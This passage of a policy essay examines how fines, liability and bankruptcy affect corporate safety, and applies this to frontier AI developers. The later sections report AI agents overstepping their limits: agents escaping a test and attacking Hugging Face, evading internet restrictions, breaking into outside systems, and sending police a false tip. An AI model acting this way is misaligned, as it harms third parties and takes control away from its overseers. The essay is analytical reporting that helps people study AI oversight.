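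Escalation works because a plant that fixes a problem promptly never pays the high fine. Plants differ in how much repairs cost them, and the EPA can't see those costs. Plants that can fix a problem cheaply do so after a warning, and the heavy fines fall mostly on the rest. In another simulation, Blundell and colleagues set fines in proportion to the damage done, as the basic theory recommends, and scaled them to produce the same amount of pollution as the existing system. Total fines were 394% higher. But making the existing system even steeper would help little, since doubling the fines on high-priority violators reduced damage by only 3.3%.

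These numbers come from a model rather than from a place where the EPA actually abandoned escalation, and the researchers lacked detailed pollution data for most plants. With rare catastrophes, a regulator also can't wait for a second catastrophe before raising the fine, so escalation has to be based on missed inspections, late repairs and near misses. A firm must not be able to delay escalation by contesting every citation, as Massey did.

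### Deferred prosecution

Prosecutors often use deferred prosecution agreements, in which they charge a company with a crime but agree to drop the charge if it pays, cooperates and behaves for a few years. These agreements became popular partly because Arthur Andersen collapsed after it was indicted. They also help prosecutors get evidence, since a full internal investigation of a large company can cost $10–30 million or more, which prosecutors can rarely afford.

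The threat behind the agreement is weak if prosecutors don't want to carry it out. Boeing breached its 2021 agreement and ended up with another. Coffee notes that several drug companies, including Pfizer, have signed one agreement after another. He also argues that companies offer up junior employees to protect their executives. In the 737 MAX case, prosecutors charged Boeing's former chief technical pilot with fraud, and a jury acquitted him.

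Coffee would offer these agreements only to companies that report themselves or whose investigation identifies a senior official. An outside law firm acceptable to both sides would investigate. These terms would give companies a reason to turn in their own executives, but could also encourage them to find a senior scapegoat.

### Personal liability

Prison threatens executives even when their company is bankrupt, and the company can't serve the sentence for them. Coffee (1980), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, argued that fines on organisations were inefficient and that the law should concentrate on the people who made the decisions. A year later he wanted prosecutors to pursue both the company and the individuals, because a large company that faces no penalty itself can easily sacrifice a middle manager and put the same pressure on the next one.

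A fairly small penalty is enough to influence a manager. The example plant's manager gains about $320,000 a year from skipping the precautions. If an inspector has a 25% chance of noticing, a personal penalty of about $1.3 million cancels that gain, provided the company doesn't reimburse it.

Don Blankenship, who ran Massey Energy when 29 miners died at Upper Big Branch, is one of the few chief executives of a large American company to go to prison over workplace safety. Prosecutors showed that he received regular reports of the mine's violations and pressed for more production, and they played recordings he had made of his own phone calls. In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules but acquitted him of the more serious charges of making false statements to investors and regulators. Six years after the explosion, he received a year in prison and a $250,000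 fine, the maximum for the offence. He had been paid about $18 million in 2009. The mine's superintendent got 21 months and its head of security got three years.

Prosecutors didn't have to prove that Blankenship caused the explosion, because the offence was conspiring to break the rules. This made a conviction possible, but the offence was only a misdemeanour. The former president of the Peanut Corporation of America was sentenced to 28 years in prison after contaminated peanut butter killed nine people. He had committed fraud, a felony, by selling food with false test results. The difference between the sentences reflects which crimes Congress treats as serious more than it reflects the number of deaths.

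Convictions like these are rare because responsibility in a large company is spread over many people. A senior executive can demand lower costs without ordering anyone to skip an inspection. If executives are guilty only when they know about a danger, they also have a reason not to find out. Coffee proposes barring a convicted company from giving its senior managers share-based bonuses while it is on probation. Nobody would have to prove which of them knew. This would penalize managers who had looked away, but also some who had no chance of discovering the problem.

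### When penalties discourage reporting

Suppose the plant's owner discovers that the precautions are missing. With a fine of $160 million and a 25% chance of detection, confessing costs $160 million, while saying nothing costs an average of $40 million this year. The owner does better still by installing the equipment without telling anyone. The fine has then made this plant safer, but the owners of other plants with the same fault don't learn about it. Raising the fine makes a quiet repair more attractive and confession less so.

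American sentencing rules give companies a large discount for reporting their own crimes, yet Coffee counts only five recipients among more than 3,000 convicted companies. That figure understates how often companies report themselves, because those that confess early may never be prosecuted and so wouldn't be in the sample. But a study he cites of several multinationals' internal records found at least two cases of misconduct per company each week, far more than the authorities hear about.

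Protected reporting separates the penalty for breaking a rule from the penalty for hiding it. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty if the pilot reports within ten days, provided the violation wasn't deliberate and didn't involve a crime or an accident. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year. Because people choose what to report, these can't be used to measure how common a problem is, but they can reveal problems nobody had thought of.

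For companies, the EPA has a similar policy. A firm that finds a violation, reports it within 21 days and fixes it can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence. The EPA can still take back whatever the firm saved by breaking the rules. This is sensible because the firm doesn't profit from the violation but loses little by admitting it. The policy excludes violations that did serious harm and repeat violations, since otherwise a company could keep breaking the rules as long as it reported each violation. Chemical companies sent in 11,000 reports after the EPA reduced its penalties in 1991, which suggests that such offers can work very well.

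Rewards for whistleblowers help expose problems that companies still don't report. In 2021 the US road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who exposed defects in the company's engines. If such rewards doubled the plant owner's chance of having to pay, from one in four to one in two, the payment needed after an accident would fall from $40 billion to $20 billion. But the reward is normally a share of the penalty, so a whistleblower would receive little where the maximum fine is a few thousand dollars, and nothing where a near miss breaks no rule.

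Leniency for companies that confess and rewards for employees who report them can strengthen each other. In price-fixing cases, American prosecutors give immunity to the first company that confesses, so each member of the cartel worries that another will confess first. A single company hiding a dangerous fault has no partners that might confess, but if its engineers could claim a reward for reporting the fault, it would have a reason to confess before they reported it.

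### Penalties that are too heavy

A penalty larger than the multiplier calls for can also make society worse off. The example plant could remove its last $20 million a year of expected harm with a wasteful $30 million measure. An owner who expected to pay twice the harm would buy the measure, because the remaining risk would otherwise cost the owner $40 million a year, and society would lose $10 million. The plant would then have to earn $70 million a year to stay open instead of $60 million. A plant that earned $65 million would close, although it does more good than harm.

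Coffee doubts that companies face too much deterrence, because insider trading and money laundering are still common. That is good evidence that penalties for those crimes are too low, but weaker evidence about industrial safety. Nobody loses anything useful if insider trading disappears, whereas a firm that fears an enormous penalty may stop making a vaccine or running a railway.

The danger is greatest when a firm can't be sure that behaving well will avoid the penalty, either because it is strictly liable or because the standard is vague. A heavy fine for failing to install specific, checkable equipment carries less of this danger, because the owner can avoid it by spending $40 million on the equipment. If inspectors wrongly fined 1% of the plants that had the equipment each year, a $160 million fine would cost a careful owner an average of $1.6 million a year. A right of appeal would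 reduce that cost, but the owner should still have to fix any immediate danger during the appeal.

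## What could AI developers lose if they caused a catastrophe?

Suppose criminals use an AI model to disable several hospitals' computers, and patients die. The model's developer might owe a fine under one of the new AI laws, and compensation if the patients' families won in court. At the end of 2026, most of the possible fines were tiny for a leading developer. The possible compensation was much larger, but nobody could be confident that a court would award it.

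### What the AI laws punish

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It deals with "catastrophic risk", which the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists the violations:

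- failing to publish a required document or send it to the state;
- making a statement that the law forbids, such as a misleading claim about catastrophic risk;
- failing to report a safety incident;
- failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework.

SB 53 does not fine developers for causing a catastrophe. A developer that published every required document on time, followed its framework and still helped cause a thousand deaths would owe nothing under the law. The developer also writes the framework, so it can lower its risk of a fine by promising less.

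California's legislators had considered much heavier penalties. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million. SB 53 once had a maximum fine of $10 million, but an amendment cut it to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The analysis also lists an amendment that narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so the state will hear about fewer near misses.

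New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, punishes similar failures. Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before amendments. Illinois' SB 315 also deals mainly with publishing, reporting and compliance.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model. It can also fine developers of the most capable models for failing to assess and reduce the serious risks those models create, which comes closest to punishing carelessness itself. The Commission doesn't have to wait for an accident before imposing these fines.

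### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published detailed accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to list its shares. Its revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). An auditor has to check the annual figures in such a filing, but usually not the later ones. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports revenue of about $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which gives a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $68 billion.

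| Maximum fine | Amount for Anthropic | Time to earn it, at third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, fine imposed in 2026 | about $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU, fine imposed in 2027 | about $1.5 billion, if the fourth quarter matches the third | 8 days |

At Anthropic's current run rate, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. But the European limit on fines is based on the previous year's revenue, which is much lower when a company is growing this fast. In 2026 the Commission could have fined Anthropic only about a fifteenth of that $2 billion.

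California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small to make a developer wait for a safety test. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%. Delaying its release for a week to finish testing would cost about $65 million in sales. At the 10% adjusted operating margin that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, the lost profit would be about $6.5 million. A developer that skipped a promised test to avoid the delay would therefore gain even if it were certain to pay the full fine. It would take seven violations, each fined the maximum, to cancel the gain.

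The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If Europe provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, a complete ban there would cost the company about $1.1 billion in sales each month. These lost sales could easily exceed the fine, just as the grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing more than its fine did.

### Could victims win in court?

The hospital patients' families could sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the deaths, both of which would be difficult.

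Courts have no settled standard for how carefully a company should test an AI model or block dangerous requests. The state laws may help fill this gap, so they could have more effect than their fines alone would. A plaintiff could point to a published framework that a developer didn't follow. A developer that broke a safety law might also find it harder to persuade a jury that it had been careful.

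To prove causation, the families would need to know which model the criminals used and what it contributed. The developer could argue that the attack would have succeeded with a competitor's model, or without AI. It could also argue that the criminals' decision to attack broke the link between the developer's conduct and the deaths. American courts often accept this defence, but not if the crime was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. Anthropic would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable, since its IPO filing warns that people could use its models to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks an attack is.

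Some victims couldn't recover anything, even from a careless developer. American courts generally don't make a defendant compensate strangers for purely financial losses. If an attack shut down a payment network for a week, most of the shops that lost sales would have no claim, even though their combined losses might be the largest part of the harm.

Developers could also face product liability claims, because a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerously defective product. Courts first have to decide whether an AI model is a product and whether free speech protections cover its output. Both questions came up when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, as The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025) describes. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead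 in May 2025, then dismissed it in January 2026 after the parties settled on confidential terms, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026) from the settlement-tracking site OpenClassActions. No appeal court ruled on either question, so the next plaintiff will have to argue them again.

Developers can still lose a lot of money in court when the law is clearer. Anthropic's 2025 accounts include $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, a copyright case brought by authors whose books it had copied. That is a third of its revenue for the year and 1,500 times California's maximum fine. The authors didn't have to link Anthropic to harm that a criminal chose to cause, and American copyright law sets damages for each work copied.

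A group of advocacy organisations is trying to sue before a catastrophe happens. According to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), they allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Courts normally compensate only people who have already suffered harm, so the case will probably be hard to win.

### Easier claims in Europe, harder ones in Illinois

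European victims will have some advantages. EU countries must put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly covers software, including AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, a court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer also owes the full amount even if someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

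The hospital patients' families could therefore have a claim even if the developer had been careful, provided they could show that the model was defective. The hospitals couldn't use the directive, because it covers only individuals. It also excludes purely financial losses and applies only to products that go on the market after the deadline. Victims have to rely on national negligence law for everything else. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make those claims easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

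A bill in Illinois that OpenAI backed in April 2026 would protect frontier AI developers from liability for critical harms if they had published their safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This would give developers a strong reason to publish the reports, and would stop a single criminal's misuse from ruining a company that had behaved well. But a developer that had published its reports would owe nothing for harm caused by mere carelessness, so Illinois liability law would give it no financial reason to take further precautions unless omitting them would be reckless.

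### Could developers pay?

Trout asked whether frontier AI developers would be judgment-proof if they suddenly owed $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most commercial insurance that any company can buy. It isn't an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost.

In mid-2025 he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, because each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had little cash and would have had to persuade investors to put in more money after the disaster. He considered xAI safer because of its computing equipment and Elon Musk's wealth. These three companies are now far richer:

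| Developer | Mid-2025, from Trout | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Run rate about $2 billion, valuation about $60 billion | Run rate about $68 billion, market value about $1.3 trillion |
| OpenAI | Revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, valuation $300 billion | Run rate reportedly $50 billion, seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion |
| xAI | Run rate about $100 million, valuation $80 billion | Part of SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion at its June listing |

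The new figures for OpenAI and for Anthropic's market value come from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The run rate it gives for OpenAI comes from one unnamed source, and OpenAI declined to comment.

Anthropic held $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, so Trout's $20 billion bill would have taken nearly all of it. Six months later, the company had $131.7 billion. In November 2026 it raised roughly $79 billion before fees by selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each, and it raised another $26 billion privately, so it could now pay a $20 billion bill many times over.

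Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has. Its agreements include at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic went bankrupt, it could cancel such contracts, but its suppliers could then claim compensation and compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

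Anthropic's market value is an unreliable guide to what victims could collect. Investors' estimates of its fair value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October 2026 to $1.2–1.3 trillion in November, without any accident. A catastrophe would probably lower the value much further, just when the company needed to sell shares. Its income could also fall quickly, because nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers and many of its large clients have no long-term contract. Trout points out that much of a young AI company's value is in its algorithms and staff. Algorithms may be hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and employees can leave.

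Insurance wouldn't fill much of the gap. Trout expects existing policies to limit what they pay for any one event and to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic warns in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident could be more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover.

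Trout concludes that judgment-proofness isn't the main reason developers take too little care. He thinks competition matters more, and he doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This conclusion goes against the interest of his employer, which sells AI insurance, because judgment-proofness is the standard argument for making firms insure. But he still recommends compulsory insurance for other reasons.

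The law professor Gabriel Weil treats judgment-proofness as the central problem, as Trout himself once did. Benjamin Gil Friedman, who proposed in 2025 that developers should share one another's unpaid liabilities, also starts from catastrophes too large for one firm to pay for. The disagreement depends largely on how much harm each has in mind. Suppose a developer could find $150 billion after a disaster, and a court had a 30% chance of holding it liable:

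- For a $20 billion disaster, its expected penalty is $6 billion, or 30% of the harm. Its assets don't matter, and the whole shortfall comes from doubt about the court.
- For a $1 trillion disaster, its expected penalty is $45 billion, or 4.5% of the harm. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 billion a year to society but only $45 million to the developer.

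Trout is probably right that the largest developers could pay for a $20 billion accident, and the case for this has become stronger since he wrote. But even a company with Alphabet's assets couldn't pay for all the harm from the much larger disasters that worry Weil and Friedman. Smaller companies may be judgment-proof in both cases.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI shows how little an AI company may have left when people with claims against it try to collect. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, historical figures or fictional characters. The company isn't a frontier AI developer, though, and the people it allegedly harmed were its own users.

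Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*. In August 2024, its founders returned to Google in a $2.7 billion deal, bringing some of its engineers. Garcia sued two months later, and other families followed. Early in 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of these cases. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. By then it had preliminary settlements with five families but still faced lawsuits and investigations by several states, CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports.

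Before Character.ai filed for bankruptcy, its bankers approached 28 possible buyers. Many liked the product, but the lawsuits and investigations put them off, according to the National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* (2026). At an auction in December, a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash, and Disney won a licence to the technology for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The total of $44.7 million is less than 2% of the value of the Google deal two years earlier. An award like the $29 million a jury gave one Boeing victim's family would take nearly two-thirds of it.

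Disney is paying much more for the staff than for the technology. It hired 66 of the 86 employees, including the chief executive, and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* on the Swedish business site Realtid. The company's creditors have no claim on that money because it is pay for future work. Hiring people from a failing company is not unusual, but this is the problem Trout described, in which much of an AI company's value can leave before its victims can collect.

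The company is trying to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so people with old claims would normally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the buyers. Bankruptcy also generally stops private lawsuits against the company and collection of its existing debts. States can still seek court orders to stop unlawful conduct, and a buyer is responsible for any harm it causes users in future. The judge let the sale process continue over the objections of 41 states, but didn't approve the protection from legal claims that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

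In early December the families still didn't know how much they would get. The sales needed the judge's approval, and on 3 December the state attorneys general and a consumer data watchdog asked to postpone the hearing by a week, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026). Bankruptcy costs come out of the proceeds before the families or other creditors get anything. Families who also sued Google are better placed because Google can easily pay. At Lac-Mégantic, too, other companies paid most of the settlement.

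We can't conclude that lawsuits destroyed Character.AI. It had lost its founders and was losing $8–9 million a month, and it blamed the cost of computing power and skilled staff as well as its legal bills. Its bankers' account of why buyers stayed away is plausible, but they had an interest in explaining a low price. We also can't tell from this case whether having so little to lose made the company careless. It introduced new limits for users under 18, but only after families had begun to sue.

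### Would a government step in?

Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the effect of expecting a government bailout or subsidy to limit one's losses. No government has rescued a frontier AI developer, so nobody knows how likely a rescue is. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for data centres. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman said OpenAI didn't want such guarantees. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout because other developers would replace any that failed.

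A competitor could take over a failed AI company's customers and data centres, which is a reasonable argument against rescuing a single company. The argument is less convincing when so many businesses depend on the same few developers. If Anthropic stopped paying for computing power, suppliers that had borrowed to build data centres for it could also get into financial trouble. A government might also want to keep a model running because hospitals or the armed forces relied on it. It may do so even if it had promised not to rescue developers. In 2008 the US government let Lehman Brothers fail and rescued AIG the next day.

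The expectation of a rescue should distort AI developers' decisions less than it distorted banks' decisions. Banks gained from it mainly by borrowing cheaply, whereas Anthropic has raised most of its money by selling shares or notes that can convert into shares. These investors would probably lose heavily in a rescue, as AIG's shareholders did. Suppliers with contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, however, are more like a bank's lenders.

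A government could also protect a developer by limiting what victims can claim. Congress did this for the airlines within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It gave them $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and capped their liability for the attacks at their insurance coverage. It also set up a public fund for the victims, but anyone who accepted money from it had to give up the right to sue the airlines. Like the developer in the hospital example, the airlines faced claims over a crime that someone else committed with their product. If terrorists misused an AI model on a similar scale, its developer would have good reason to ask Congress for the same treatment.

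## Do AI developers invest in safety without being compelled to?

AI developers spent money on safety even though the fines a leading developer could expect at the end of 2026 were mostly too small to justify much of this spending. They tested their models for dangerous abilities, built filters against misuse and employed researchers to work on controlling future systems, though the law required little of this. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their work after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Neither company had paid a fine for the break-ins, but both took their most expensive measures only after them.

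### What developers gain from safety

Much safety work also makes a product better. Trout gives the example of hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact. Banks are slow to trust an unreliable model with important work, so a developer that solved the problem would win customers. Competition should therefore lead developers to prevent the frequent accidents that customers notice, but it gives them much less reason to prevent rare catastrophes, whose odds customers can't judge.

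Employees can also put pressure on a developer by threatening to leave, since rivals are keen to hire them and California doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned over its dismissal of Sam Altman. They weren't asking for more safety, however, and employees who own shares may prefer faster growth.

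Developers also have reason to fear the public's reaction to an accident. In a poll reported in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast". A serious accident could turn that opinion into strict laws, as accidents have in other industries.

### The race for market share

A developer that delays a model to test it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer cuts corners because it can't trust the others not to, even if all would prefer to slow down. The paper quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been "dragging [his] feet on AI" until he realised it would happen with or without him.

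Trout adds that the people who run these companies think the stakes are enormous. Several have said publicly that the most advanced AI could transform or even destroy civilisation, so they may care more about building it first than an ordinary business would. A young company may also worry more about falling behind and losing its investors within a year or two than about a disaster that will probably never happen. Anthropic is now much richer than when Trout wrote, but it still needs its revenue to grow quickly to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy.

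Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks. He cites news reports that some rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or finished them only after releasing the model, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The news reports are the stronger evidence because they describe what companies did. The survey covers only experts' preferences, so it doesn't show whether companies spend less on safety research than it would be worth.

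### Research that rivals can copy

Suppose a tool for controlling AI models would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million in expected losses. The tool would be worth $200 million to the industry, but if the others could copy it for free, the developer that paid for it would gain only $40 million, so no developer would build it alone. If the tool also protected the public, the loss from not building it would be even larger.

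Friedman thinks many safety tools are like this because they are software that other companies can easily copy or reverse-engineer. The problem is worst for basic research into new ways of building safe systems. Developers have worked hard to improve existing training methods, which also make their products more useful. A developer could keep a discovery secret to stay ahead, but then its rivals' models would remain dangerous.

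### A reputation that all developers share

After the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the public and regulators in each country turned against the whole nuclear industry. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout expects a major AI accident to damage other developers in the same way. If the accident cost the industry $100 billion in lost business, a developer with a fifth of the market might lose about $20 billion. That developer would have no financial reason to count the other $80 billion when deciding how careful to be.

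A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to check on one another. American nuclear operators set up their joint safety institute after realising that they were "hostages of each other". AI developers may find this kind of cooperation harder. Most nuclear operators served separate regions and didn't compete for customers, whereas an AI developer might gain customers from a rival's accident if the public blamed only that rival.

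### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Agents with the same abilities could have done far more damage elsewhere, so the attack resembled a near miss.

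Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced this on 21 July. But the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their tests.

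OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work:

- In August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- In September an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models in which they could use outside tools.
- Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

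OpenAI hasn't said what this cost. If a two-week pause delayed a model that would have raised its revenue by 5%, the company would have lost about $96 million in sales, based on its reported run rate of $50 billion. Shelving a similar model would cost about $200 million in sales a month. Either loss would be far larger than California's maximum fine for a violation.

OpenAI was less thorough about disclosure. It published a 37-page report on the attack in August and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. But it limited their analysis to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded most of the weeks in which OpenAI had missed the warning signs. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost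 control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and not all of them were cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

One incident involved the online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government learned of the breach only after a delay. In October OpenAI said it had notified the organisations affected by its incidents. The delay matters even if nobody misuses the data, because a government can't check what was taken or fix the weakness until it knows about the breach.

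### Anthropic's review of its own tests

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' computer systems during security tests. The first incident happened in April, and Anthropic didn't notice it for about three months. It started looking through its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. Casar's office also pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. OpenAI's disclosure therefore helped expose a problem at a rival, which is one of the main benefits of reporting accidents openly.

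Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company had halted outside security tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, the move costs $150 million annually, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's run rate. The products they would otherwise have been building are probably a larger loss. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by 31 August Anthropic was ready to restart testing under new rules and planned an independent review by METR.

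Anthropic had also failed to apply one of its voluntary precautions fully. In May 2025 it introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but it ran 133 million chats with contractors without them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted eleven months, until April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it in a report that August. Anthropic deserves some credit for building the filters and for admitting the gap, which an outsider would have struggled to discover. The episode also shows that a gap in a voluntary safeguard can last for months when nobody outside the company checks it.

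### Were these responses voluntary?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up revenue and staff time before any court or regulator had penalised them. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a firm spends on safety only as much as it saves in expected fines and damages. The direct harm was small, so the companies weren't just trying to avoid a large compensation bill.

However, they had other selfish reasons to act. The agents had compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. A model that ignores its limits is hard to sell to businesses, so delaying GPT-6.1 Astra may have protected customers as much as outsiders. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it quiet for long. In August a group of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General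 Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Both companies could reasonably expect stricter laws if they did nothing.

The timing is more worrying. OpenAI had warnings from May but didn't pause training until after the July attack. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal that its models could misbehave this seriously, and the company added tests for the behaviour only afterwards. A company can learn from an attack that exposes five datasets, but it might not get the chance to after an attack on a power grid.

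More incidents followed in October, when Anthropic's models tried to access government websites and one sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. This may mean the new measures were inadequate, or that people were now looking harder for such behaviour. We also can't see the accidents developers prevented, so the public record probably makes their earlier precautions look worse than they were.

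### Investigations, but no penalties yet

By early December 2026, no penalty, settlement or official finding had followed from the summer's break-ins.

| Authority | Action | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October | Investigation continuing |
| California | Sued OpenAI on 16 November | No ruling |
| European Commission | Asked both companies for information in October | Considering formal proceedings |

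The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, began its inquiry in the summer. It sent each company more than 50 pages of demands and plans to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm if their instructions to agents in security tests lead to hacking.

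California is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's reported revenue. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements, might produce a much larger sum. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change its practices could matter far more than the fines. Profits may be harder to recover, because the model mainly responsible for the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

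OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. That is a fair complaint about California's choice of defendant, but it doesn't justify OpenAI's own monitoring. Eight states had also sued OpenAI in October, but over ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users.

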